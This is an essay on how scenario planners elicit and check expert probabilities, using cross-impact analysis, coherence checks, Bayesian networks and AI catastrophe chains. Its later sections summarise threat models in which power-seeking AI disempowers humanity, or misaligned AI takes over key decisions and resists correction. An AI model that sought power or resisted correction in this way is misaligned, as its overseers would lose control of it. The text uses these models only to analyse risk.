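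Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, so the case for CIB has to come from what its users say it is for. Weimer-Jehle argues that knowledge of social and political systems is often only qualitative, and notes that critics of earlier cross-impact methods objected to basing complex calculations on expert judgement. Experts who refuse to give a probability may still be willing to say that one development strongly promotes another. In *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre that maintains the method, recommends its results for planning, developing strategies and analysing interventions. Schweizer interprets consistent combinations as self-reinforcing, long-term trends and inconsistent ones as unstable or transitional.

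In the most explicit recent response, *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Ross (2026) repeats the criticism by Salo and colleagues and concedes that CIB supplies neither scenario probabilities nor cautious limits on risk, even with extensions that simulate shocks and pathways. Schweizer, too, saw the emissions test as a first step towards assigning probabilities to scenarios.

The defence works for planners who want to know where a system could settle. It works less well for catastrophe, because a dangerous combination need not last. An unstable race between two states could end in war within a year, and the war would be just as harmful even if the race could not have continued. Kosow reports a similar complaint from researchers who study how societies change. They regard inconsistencies as signs of change and have begun to focus on slightly inconsistent scenarios. In one of Ross's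 simulations of decarbonisation, 43% of the periods ended in an inconsistent combination, though partly because Ross limited how far the factors could adjust within each period.

It is unclear whether anyone has applied CIB to AI threat models. The closest known use is by the Cascade Institute, the Canadian research centre behind *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, which is building a model of how crises in different global systems could reinforce each other. The model has ten systems with three to five possible states each, which gives between 59,049 and about 9.8 million combinations. The institute uses CIB to find the stable combinations, in which the states support each other, so the results could omit a disaster that happens between one stable combination and the next.

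### What a pass or a fail says about coverage

Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score in a matrix by the same positive number leaves the consistent combinations unchanged. A panel that gives every influence a strength of 1 therefore gets the same list as a panel that gives every influence a strength of 3, even though the two could disagree widely about how much probability those combinations cover. In the AI example, the three combinations that pass would hold 38% of the probability if the influences were so weak that all eight combinations were about equally likely, and nearly 100% if the influences were so strong that the world almost always ended up in one of those three.

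The list can also change for reasons that have little to do with the experts' beliefs. Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026) point out in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* that CIB adds up scores as if the steps between them were equal, although experts have only ranked the influences. If a score of 3 meant an influence five times as strong as a score of 1, different combinations might pass. Ross's pathway simulations test a related weakness by varying the scores at random. They use a matrix of 15 factors from Ross and Ross's *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), in which language models stood in for the experts. With uncertain scores and random shocks, 2.8% of 500 simulated pathways ended in high emissions, compared with a share at or near zero in the other simulations. Ross warns against reading such shares as probabilities, but they show that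 a combination can be missing because the analysts treated uncertain scores as exact.

Suppose the experts in the steel study had used CIB. They thought strong competition less likely with strong environmental pressure than without it, so they might have scored the influence on strong competition as −1 for strong pressure and +1 for its absence, and every other influence as 0. Four combinations would then pass: 110, 010, 101 and 001. The check would have exposed the planners' error in excluding 110, which had a probability of 20%. But it would have rejected 111 and 011, which the planners had also excluded and which had a combined probability of 40%. Using CIB would have repeated the planners' mistake of treating a development that becomes less likely as one that won't happen.

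A combination outside the scenario set is therefore worth examining if it is consistent or falls short of consistency by only a point or two. An inconsistent combination may still be likely, so inconsistency alone doesn't justify excluding it. Planners could use CIB to list candidate combinations and then ask experts how probable they are.

CIB does not save many questions either. For yes-or-no hypotheses, if false always gets the opposite score to true, CIB requires 12 scores for three hypotheses and 144 for nine. SMIC requires the same number of conditional probabilities, plus the marginal probability of each hypothesis. A group of AI planners with nine hypotheses could keep CIB's scores, ask nine more questions to get the marginal probabilities, and calculate an upper limit on coverage from those probabilities, as in the steel study.

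## Detecting and repairing incoherent probabilities

Experts' answers are coherent if at least one joint distribution satisfies all of them, and a range of coverage exists only if they are coherent. Experts often give incoherent answers, so a planning group must change some of them before it can calculate coverage. Depending on the changes, an excluded combination that an expert thought very unlikely can look like a serious gap.

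### Checking pairs, then the whole set

The simplest check applies when an expert has given several answers about the same two hypotheses. In the fictitious AI example, a sharp speed-up (F) has a probability of 0.50, unintended goals (M) have a probability of 0.40, and the probability of M given F is 0.50. M can be true with F or without it, so:

P(M) = P(M given F)P(F) + P(M given not F)P(not F)

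0.40 = 0.50 × 0.50 + P(M given not F) × 0.50

The probability of M given that F is false must therefore be 0.30. An expert who answers 0.50, perhaps because they see no link between F and M, implies that P(M) is 0.50, which contradicts their earlier answer of 0.40. An interviewer can spot this without a calculator, because a marginal probability always lies between the two conditional ones.

If the expert has instead given the probability that two hypotheses are both true, that answer has to stay within these limits:

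max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The probability that F and M both happen must lie between 0 and 0.40, so P(M given F) cannot exceed 0.40/0.50, or 80%. The upper limit comes from the conjunction rule, under which two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Checking the lower limit would have exposed the steel group's error.

Answers can pass these checks for every pair and still conflict. Suppose an expert gives F, M and C a probability of 0.50 each, and gives each pair a probability of 0.05 of both being true, because the three developments seem to work against each other. Each 0.05 is within the limits for a pair, which are 0 and 0.50. But at least two of the three hypotheses must match, meaning that they are both true or both false. The probabilities that F and M match, that F and C match, and that M and C match must therefore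 add up to at least 1. According to this expert, any two hypotheses are both true with probability 0.05 and both false with probability 1 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.05, so they match with probability 0.10. The three matching probabilities add up to only 0.30, so no joint distribution fits the expert's answers.

The linear programme that calculates the range of coverage also finds every conflict of this kind, because it has no solution when the answers are incoherent. The simpler checks remain useful because they can be done during an interview and show the expert what the problem is.

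### Why incoherent odds guarantee a loss

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the best-known reason to care about coherence. He treated a probability as a price. An expert who gives F a probability of 0.50 should be willing to either buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if F is true.

If the expert with the three conflicting pairs buys one ticket on each hypothesis, for $1.50 in total, and sells one ticket on each pair, for $0.15 in total, the expert pays $1.35 overall.

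| Hypotheses that come true | Expert collects | Expert pays out | Result after the $1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | −$1.35 |
| One | $1 | $0 | −$0.35 |
| Two | $2 | $1 | −$0.35 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$1.35 |

The expert loses at least 35 cents whatever happens, even though they accepted only prices they considered fair. This cannot happen if the prices are coherent, meaning that some joint distribution fits them. Each ticket then costs exactly its average payout under that distribution, so any set of bets has an average result of zero and cannot lose in every case.

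If no joint distribution fits the expert's answers, the same linear programme yields a set of bets that loses whatever happens, and those bets show which answers conflict. This helps because, as Salo and colleagues point out, analysts who need to drop or relax some of an expert's statements can rarely tell which are more wrong than the others. The bets can narrow the search, but they don't settle which answers to change. In this example they involve all six.

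De Finetti's argument assumes that people will buy and sell at the same price. An expert who is unsure might buy a ticket on F only below 40 cents and sell one only above 60, which makes them much harder to trap in a sure loss. Also, no one could collect on a ticket that pays out after human extinction. The argument still shows that the answers cannot all be right, which is what a planning group needs to know.

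### How often people break the rules

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who was deeply concerned with social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller", which breaks the conjunction rule.

Other versions of the question reduced the error without eliminating it. When the broader option was that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% of 75 students still rated it less likely than her being a feminist bank teller. When 60 students chose which statement to bet on, 56% chose the narrower one. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error.

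Experts also made this error in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. In one case, a woman had a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of answers ranked the typical and unusual symptoms together above the unusual one alone. Misreading the question does not explain this result, because 60 of the 62 doctors asked confirmed that they took each symptom to be one of those the patient had, not the only one.

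The experiment closest to scenario planning involved 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of its estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and its mean was 0.47%. Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, though no individual contradicted themselves because each saw only one version. A planning group could raise its measured coverage in the same way if it showed experts its own scenarios as causal stories and the excluded combinations as bare lists.

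These results may overstate the problem for a well-run elicitation. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the Linda experiment with small payments for correct answers, and significantly fewer people committed the fallacy. The share also fell sharply when participants could consult each other, especially in groups of three. The researchers doubt that the fallacy matters much in real economic decisions.

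Choosing between two statements about Linda is also much easier than estimating the probability of a scenario. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people for numerical probabilities of events that required three independent things to happen. The results were similar across several ways of asking. Fewer than half of the respondents consistently gave the whole event a probability no higher than that of its least likely part. Those events had three parts, whereas one scenario on the Centre for Future Generations' list has nine.

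### Conditional questions and their alternatives

In cross-impact methods, experts judge single hypotheses and pairs instead of whole combinations. This removes one source of error but introduces another, because the judgments about pairs can be inconsistent. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found in several controlled settings that people's conditional probabilities often violated the rules of probability. Consistency depended partly on whether people reasoned from cause to effect or from effect to cause, and on whether one event made the other more or less likely.

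Violations became significantly rarer when people had a table of joint probabilities to help them. For F and M, such a table would look like this:

| | M true | M false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| F false | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

An expert who wants the probability of M given not F to be 50% has to enter 0.25 instead of 0.15, and can then see the total for M rise to 0.50. The expert can resolve the contradiction by choosing between 0.15 and 0.25.

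In the AI example, answers about single events and pairs left coverage anywhere between 50% and 70%. Questions about three or more events together are therefore sometimes needed, although Moskowitz and Sarin also concluded that they never are, because answers about single events and pairs leave little room for variation.

It is also unclear whether building a probability from its parts makes it more accurate. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, had 36 people forecast real events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months. Some questions were about single events and others about compound ones. The researchers also calculated probabilities for the compound events from the same people's marginal and conditional answers. The calculated probabilities were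 no better calibrated than the direct ones, meaning they matched the actual frequency of events no more closely. The answer format mattered more, as 29 of the 36 people were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports the opposite result. Probabilities calculated from conditional answers were more accurate than those people gave directly, and changed less when people answered the same questionnaire again. The study attributes the benefit to the arithmetic of combining several answers, which partly cancels their random errors and makes the result less extreme. If so, decomposition helps when experts' errors are random, but does not protect against a mistaken belief that affects every answer.

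*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking people how two things are related. In its two experiments, asking directly for a correlation, a number from −1 to 1, gave the most accurate results. According to a review, *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), the participants were business students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight, or the prices of two shares. Conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often fell outside the possible limits. A seven-point verbal scale, from a very strong negative relationship to a very strong positive one, did well for both accuracy and coherence.

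Planners should be careful about switching to correlations on this evidence. Werner and colleagues cite other researchers who found that even trained statisticians struggle to estimate them. The students were also judging quantities that vary over a range, and correlations behave differently for yes-or-no hypotheses:

correlation of F and M = [P(F and M) − P(F)P(M)] / √[P(F)P(not F)P(M)P(not M)] = 0.05/0.245 ≈ 0.20

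With these marginals, the correlation cannot exceed 0.82, even if M is never true without F. An expert who thought the link was nearly perfect and answered 0.90 would unknowingly be giving an incoherent answer.

### One conflict, several repairs

A planning group that finds a conflict can take it back to the expert, adjust all the answers by calculation, or replace the exact answers with ranges. The side effects of these repairs are easiest to see in the example where F, M and C each have a probability of 50% and each pair has a probability of 5%. The scenario set is still 111, 010, 001 and 000.

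If the group asks the expert to resolve the conflict, the result depends on which answers the expert changes. The expert could keep the pair probabilities at 5% and lower the three marginals just enough to remove the conflict, or keep the marginals and raise the pair probabilities.

Least-squares adjustment finds the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from the original answers. It is related to the quadratic programme in SMIC. Here it moves every answer by 5.8 percentage points, lowering the marginal probabilities and raising the probabilities for pairs.

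Replacing each answer with a range does not resolve the conflict, but it lets the linear programme find every joint distribution within the ranges. There is no solution unless the ranges extend at least 5.8 points in each direction. The last row of the table uses 10 points.

| Repair | Each hypothesis | Each pair | Excluded combination 110 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert lowers the marginals | 38.3% | 5% | 5% | 57% |
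| Least squares | 44.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 45% |
| Expert raises the pairs | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33% |
| Ranges of ±10 points | 40–60% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 25–75% |

The probability of combination 110, in which several rivals advance rapidly with systems that pursue unintended goals, more than triples between the first row and the third. The expert gave F and M only a 5% chance of both being true, so 110 could have at most 5%, but least squares gives it 10.8%. A group that saw only the adjusted figures might write a new scenario for 110 to fill a gap that the adjustment created.

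The first three repairs also give the benign scenario, 000, a probability of exactly zero, although the expert never said it was impossible. Each of these repairs stops as soon as the answers become coherent, and at that point no probability is left for 000. As with the zeros in SEMA's offshore oil study, planners would be wrong to treat this zero as the expert's judgement.

Milder conflicts affect coverage less. Take the expert who gave P(M given not F) as 50% instead of 30%, and suppose C depends on F and M as in the original example. Coverage is 60% if the expert corrects that answer, 57% if they raise P(M) to 50% instead, and 51% if they lower P(M given F) to 30%.

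Collins, Mandel and colleagues note in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that when the rules linking the answers involve only addition and subtraction, as they do for marginals and pairs, least squares gives a unique adjusted set that is guaranteed to be more accurate than the original. Accuracy here means the total squared error over all the answers. If only F came true, the total for the expert's six answers would fall from 0.758 to 0.737. But the guarantee does not apply to each probability separately, or to others calculated from them. In the same case, the adjustment would have raised the probability of 110, which would not have happened, from at most 5% to 10.8%.

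Returning the conflict to the expert may reveal a misunderstanding. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 doctors their own errors in a group discussion, the doctors did not defend the errors, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Other conflicts arise from answers that are each reasonable. Duperrin and Godet's expert, for example, imagined the catastrophe coming first in one answer and the law coming first in the other. Least squares would average these answers to two different questions. An expert who saw the conflict could explain it, and the analysts could then reword the hypotheses. Werner and colleagues add that experts may lose confidence in a result if they disagree with how someone else adjusted their answers.

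Experts should revise their answers before they or the interviewer learn how each change would affect coverage. Otherwise, a planning group could steer them towards the revisions that make its own scenarios look best. If a conflict remains, the group can use probability ranges and report the resulting range of coverage, even if it is as uninformative as 25% to 75%.

### Preventing conflicts with software

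Software can prevent incoherence by showing experts, before each question, which answers are consistent with their earlier ones. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*, tested such a program with seven flood and river specialists, who estimated how strongly peak flows in ten tributaries of the Meuse were correlated. The specialists drew a diagram of the dependencies and entered correlations within the limits the program displayed. The researchers could check the estimates for nine of the tributaries against measurements from 106 periods of high water, and all seven specialists came close to the observed correlations.

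That is encouraging, but the specialists knew the rivers well and could reason from rainfall and geography. For hypotheses about AI, the limits could do more harm, because an expert who made a mistake early on would have to change later answers to fit it. Suppose the expert in the last example had used such a program and had already entered 50% for each hypothesis, 5% for F and M, and 5% for F and C. The program would then accept only answers between 40% and 50% for M and C. Even an expert who thought M and C were unlikely to occur together would have to say that, if one occurred, the other had at least an 80% chance of occurring too.

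With the lowest permitted answer, the excluded combination 011 would have a probability of 40%, and coverage would be 10%. If the question about F and M had come last, 110 would have had the 40%. The answers would be coherent in both cases, and nobody could tell from them later that there had been a conflict. A program should therefore let experts change earlier answers when they reach a limit they disagree with, and record when this happens.

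### Whether coherent experts are more accurate

Nobody can yet check most forecasts about advanced AI, and coherence alone does not show that they are accurate. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, explain that coherence is necessary for reliable accuracy but does not ensure it. They compare it to the consistency of a metre rule's measurements. A rule that is really 99 centimetres long gives consistent measurements that are all wrong, while an elastic one gives inconsistent measurements that are generally wrong too. They also report that studies in 1988 and 1994 found no relationship between people's coherence and their calibration.

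Collins and colleagues object that those studies had too few participants to detect a relationship, and that their measure of coherence let errors in opposite directions cancel out. They cite *How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), which found that "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, were more coherent than other forecasters.

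Such a connection could help a group decide whose answers to trust. Collins and colleagues tested this on data from two experiments, published by Karvetski and others in 2013, in which 58 students judged statements about 60 topics. On one topic, students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. The probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability for "one of the two". Collins and colleagues adjusted each student's answers by least squares, then averaged them across students, giving more weight to those whose answers had needed less adjustment.

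In the best case, with simulated groups of 100 and very strong weighting, the average error was 21.4% lower than with equal weights. The method worked better when related questions were far apart in the questionnaire. A student who knew the answer was Armstrong would still answer consistently, while one who was guessing would have forgotten their earlier guess. When the questions came one after another, guessers could make their answers consistent too.

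This suggests that coherence mainly identified the students who knew a particular answer. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics instead, the improvement was small and inconsistent. Nobody on an AI panel already knows whether one actor will control the most capable systems, so coherence may reveal much less about its members. However, Collins and colleagues cite studies of real forecasts in which coherence weighting improved group predictions about sport, the economy and US presidential elections. A planning group could spread related questions across its questionnaire and calculate coverage with and without the weights, but it would have little reason to prefer the weighted figure if the two differed.

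How much incoherence reveals about an expert also depends on what causes it. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2014), Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argue that most of it is random noise. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling instances and counting how many fit, but they miscount each instance with a small probability d. If the correct count would give p, the average answer is:

(1 − 2d)p + d

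With d at 10%, people would on average report a probability of 5% as 14%, while a probability of 50% would stay at 50%. The model predicts that some rules will fail on average and others hold. For example, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) should average zero because the errors cancel, and it came close to zero in Costello and Watts's experiments.

If they are right, an incoherent expert may have sensible beliefs but report them imprecisely, and excluding that expert would lose useful information. Asking more questions and averaging the answers would reduce the scatter but not remove the upward bias in small probabilities, so a panel could still overestimate rare excluded combinations.

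Noise probably does not explain all incoherence. If it affected every question equally, the average answer for a conjunction would still be no higher than for its part, so noise could not lead 85% of people to rank "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". Either conjunctions are noisier than single events or, as Tversky and Kahneman believe, people judge them partly by how well they fit a story. Wright, Bolger and Rowe similarly conclude that random error accounts for much, but not all, of the poor calibration researchers have observed.

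An expert can also be coherent because they are certain of something false. A student sure that Aldrin was the first man on the moon would give 0% for Armstrong, 100% for Aldrin and 100% for one of the two, and would pass every check. Collins and colleagues found that very strong coherence weighting often favoured answers that were both coherent and certain. These were usually right in a general-knowledge quiz, but the errors were large when they were wrong. On an AI panel, an expert certain that leading systems would pursue unintended goals could easily be coherent, and would give no probability to scenario 101, in which one actor pulls far ahead with systems that do what it wants. Strong weighting could then make scenario 101 seem safe to exclude, even if most of the panel thought it likely.

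## Eliciting a Bayesian network

Experts can contradict themselves only when one answer limits what the others can be. A Bayesian network avoids such limits by having experts answer different questions. It consists of a diagram, with arrows to each hypothesis from the ones it directly depends on, and a table of conditional probabilities for each hypothesis. Any probabilities experts put in the tables produce a coherent joint distribution. A network usually needs far fewer numbers than there are combinations, because whoever draws the diagram leaves out some arrows. Each missing arrow constrains the joint distribution before any expert has given a probability.

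### From arrows to a joint distribution

To build a network for the fictitious AI example, the planning group puts the hypotheses in an order, say F, M, C, and decides which earlier hypotheses each one directly depends on. These are its parents. Suppose the group draws an arrow from F to M, and arrows from both F and M to C. Experts then give one probability for each combination of answers to a hypothesis's parents:

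| Hypothesis | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| F (sharp speed-up) | None | 0.50 |
| M (unintended goals) | F | 0.50 if F is true, 0.30 if not |
| C (one actor in control) | F and M | 0.60 if both are true, 0.60 if only F is, 0.33 if only M is, 0.14 if neither is |

The probability of a combination is the product of one entry from each table:

p(s) = Π P(answer to hypothesis i, given the answers to its parents)

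The probability of 101 is the probability that F is true (0.50), times the probability that M is false given that F is true (1 − 0.50), times the probability that C is true given that F is true and M is false (0.60). This gives 0.15, as in the original joint distribution.

The eight products add up to 1 whatever the experts answer, so checking the sum won't reveal mistakes. If an expert answered 0.90 instead of 0.30 for the probability of M without F, the marginal probability of M would rise from 40% to 70%. This wouldn't contradict any other answer, because nobody asked for that marginal. Analysts should therefore calculate the marginals and show them to the expert, who may find them absurd.

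This network needs seven numbers, as many as any joint distribution over three hypotheses, because it has every possible arrow. The saving comes with more hypotheses. A joint distribution over six has 63 unknowns. If each hypothesis has at most two parents, the first in the order needs one number, the second at most two, and the other four at most four each:

1 + 2 + 4 × 4 = 19

Nine hypotheses need at most 31 numbers under the same limit, instead of 511. SMIC, by comparison, needs 66 answers for six hypotheses.

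For six hypotheses, marginals and pairs provide 21 numbers but usually only narrow coverage to a range, while the 19 numbers in a network give a single figure. The network's missing arrows supply the extra information. Six hypotheses allow 15 arrows, and a network with at most two parents per hypothesis has no more than nine, so at least six are missing. Each missing arrow is a judgement of conditional independence, meaning that an earlier hypothesis adds no information about a later one once the later one's parents are known. Roponen and Salo's stepwise method relies on the same kind of judgement when it builds a joint distribution from cross-impact answers.

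A wrong judgement of this kind may do little harm. Suppose the group leaves out the arrow from M to C, and experts give C a probability of 60% if F is true and 20% if F is false. Coverage then rises from 60% to 62%, and catastrophe coverage rises from 48% to 51%. But the probability of the excluded combination 011 also falls from 5% to 3%, although no expert has said that it should.

The arrows also cannot form a loop. Duperrin and Godet's expert could not draw one arrow from the ecological catastrophe to the environmental law and another back. The expert would have to split the two events by date, for example into a catastrophe before 2030, a law by 2032 and a catastrophe after that. This makes the network larger, but the expert must then state which event comes first.

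### Shortcuts for large tables

Each additional parent doubles the size of a table, so a hypothesis with five parents needs 32 probabilities. Many of them concern situations that no expert has thought about. A common shortcut, called noisy-OR, asks for only one number per parent, pⱼ, which is the probability that parent j would bring about the outcome by itself. A program calculates the rest:

P(outcome, given its parents) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × Π (1 − pⱼ), over the parents j that are true

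The extra number p₀, known as the leak, is the probability of the outcome when none of its listed causes is present, so it covers any causes left off the list. Noisy-OR assumes that each cause can produce the outcome on its own and that no cause makes another more or less effective.

The planning group could use noisy-OR to avoid asking for all eight values of q(s), the chance of catastrophe in each combination. It would ask about 000, which gives the leak, and about the three combinations in which only one hypothesis is true. Noisy-OR would then supply the other four:

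| Combination | q(s) from the experts | q(s) from noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 101 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 011 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 111 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The overall probability of catastrophe falls from 17% to 12%, and catastrophe coverage rises from 48% to 53%. The largest error is in the excluded combination 110. Noisy-OR cannot represent the interaction in the experts' numbers, where a sharp speed-up is not very dangerous alone but makes unintended goals much more dangerous, perhaps because it leaves less time to correct them.

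Ranked nodes are another shortcut, for factors measured on an ordered scale such as very low to very high. Experts give each parent a weight and say how much uncertainty remains, and a program fills in the table by centring the outcome on the parents' weighted average. In its basic form, the method assumes that each parent always pushes in the same direction and that a high value of one can make up for a low value of another. It would fit badly if concentrated control over AI raised the risk when AI had unintended goals but lowered it otherwise.

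Analysts sometimes set the leak to zero. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do so for simplicity in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, though they acknowledge that the leak normally accounts for causes outside the model. In their model, the outcome is therefore impossible unless one of the listed causes occurs, whatever an expert might have said about other causes.

### How long it takes and what goes wrong

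Drawing the diagram tends to be easier than filling in the tables. Around 2000, Linda van der Gaag and colleagues worked with two specialists from the Netherlands Cancer Institute to build a network that would help doctors choose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. They found the structure fairly straightforward, but existing ways of asking for probabilities were a major obstacle. So they wrote each question in ordinary language beside a scale marked with both words and numbers, which let them collect many probabilities in a reasonable time. In a preliminary test on real patients, the network gave the correct cancer stage for 85% of them, but nobody can test a network about AI catastrophe in this way.

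The best recent evidence about Bayesian networks about AI comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that models how AI could help people carry out cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Working on one model, of a ransomware attack on a small business, each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values. The experts wrote down their reasons, discussed them at an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then gave all their estimates again.

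A single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. The team had built nine, so it used a language model playing five experts to supply the numbers for eight of them.

Some of the human answers were odd. One expert, asked to estimate a quantity for attackers with AI, gave a third of the figure supplied for attackers without it. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of AI ability. Neither answer breaks the rules of probability, so a coherence check would not have caught either. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, but for others the two were almost unrelated.

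The SaferAI team also tested whether a reviewer would notice false numbers. It altered three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and cybersecurity has a long record of real attacks to compare the numbers with.

### Chains that rule out other routes

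Leaving an arrow out of the network sets the strength of that link to zero. Treating a step as necessary is a stronger assumption, because it sets the probability of catastrophe to zero in every combination of outcomes where that step fails.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) contains the best-known example in AI. Its argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, and that plan with an accurate understanding of what power would let them do. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table, calculated from those figures, shows the probability that each premise is the first to fail.

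| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Probability that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 35.0% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13.0% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 31.2% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
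| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8.1% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith considered them tentative, reporting that the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

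Six yes-or-no premises have 64 combinations, and the calculation counts catastrophe in only one of them. If a planning group adopted the chain as its complete model of AI catastrophe and wrote a single scenario in which all six premises hold, its catastrophe coverage would be 100%. That would remain true even if experts replaced every number in the table, because the chain's structure excludes catastrophe from the other 63 combinations.

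Carlsmith calls estimates based on the chain lower bounds, because the chain is not complete. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking AI that does not fit all the premises, but describes this adjustment as especially unprincipled. With that addition, the single scenario would cover between 72% and 84% of the probability of this kind of catastrophe.

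Those one or two points imply an average chance of catastrophe of 1% to 2% in the 95% of futures where the chain breaks. They also exclude catastrophes that do not centre on power-seeking AI, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. If the average chance of any kind of AI catastrophe in those futures were 5%, the other routes would add 4.7 points, and the single scenario would cover only 52% of the total probability.

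The group could ask one more question per step: if the chain breaks here, how likely is an AI catastrophe anyway? This adds six numbers, each working like a leak. The answer for the third premise would matter most if experts thought misuse likely. In the 31% of futures where the chain breaks there, developers can build very capable AI and have good reasons to do so, but building AI that avoids unintended power-seeking is not much harder than building AI that doesn't. Futures like 101, in which one actor pulls far ahead with systems that do what it wants, could be among these.

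### Two routes to doom

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a tree with two routes to catastrophe. It has four questions: whether AI that outperforms humans at all economically valuable tasks arrives (p₁), whether it takes over key decisions (p₂), whether its goals are misaligned with human flourishing (p₃), and, if they are aligned at first, whether it resists correction when circumstances change (p₄). Either kind of failure leads to human extinction or permanent loss of power:

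p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

In the tree, existential risk from AI is zero if very capable AI arrives but does not take over. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their focus on takeover leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. Experts may consider such risks important. The researchers surveyed in 2020 gave war and misuse together an average of at least 30% of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and neither scenario requires AI to take over.

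Leaving these routes out makes the total probability of catastrophe too low, so in a coverage test the model's scenarios appear to cover more of it than they do. The omission does not weaken the economic argument that even a low risk of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety, because a higher total risk would only strengthen that argument.

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the four probabilities, so they chose illustrative values that roughly match public statements about the overall risk. Very different values can give nearly the same p(doom). If all four are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. If they are 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, it is 20%. A scenario about AI that is misaligned from the start would cover 67% of the probability of doom with the first set of values but only 46% with the second. An expert's overall p(doom) is therefore little help in deciding which scenarios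 a group needs.

### The case for long chains

Critics have argued that long chains of premises make catastrophe seem too unlikely. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, in which case each added premise lowers the result. For example, ten premises at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%.

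Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible but points out that a short argument can hide steps that must all happen, and that some outcomes do require many steps. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. The agreement is weak evidence because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The shorter version should give a slightly higher figure, because it no longer requires strong incentives and so includes more futures, but Carlsmith regards differences of a percentage point or two as noise.

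Some reviewers thought the argument should run in the other direction, since a good outcome also needs several things to go right. Someone who gave 90% to each of six such conditions would put the chance of a good outcome at only 53%. Splitting either outcome into steps and multiplying their probabilities makes that outcome look less likely, so it is worth asking for both versions and comparing them.

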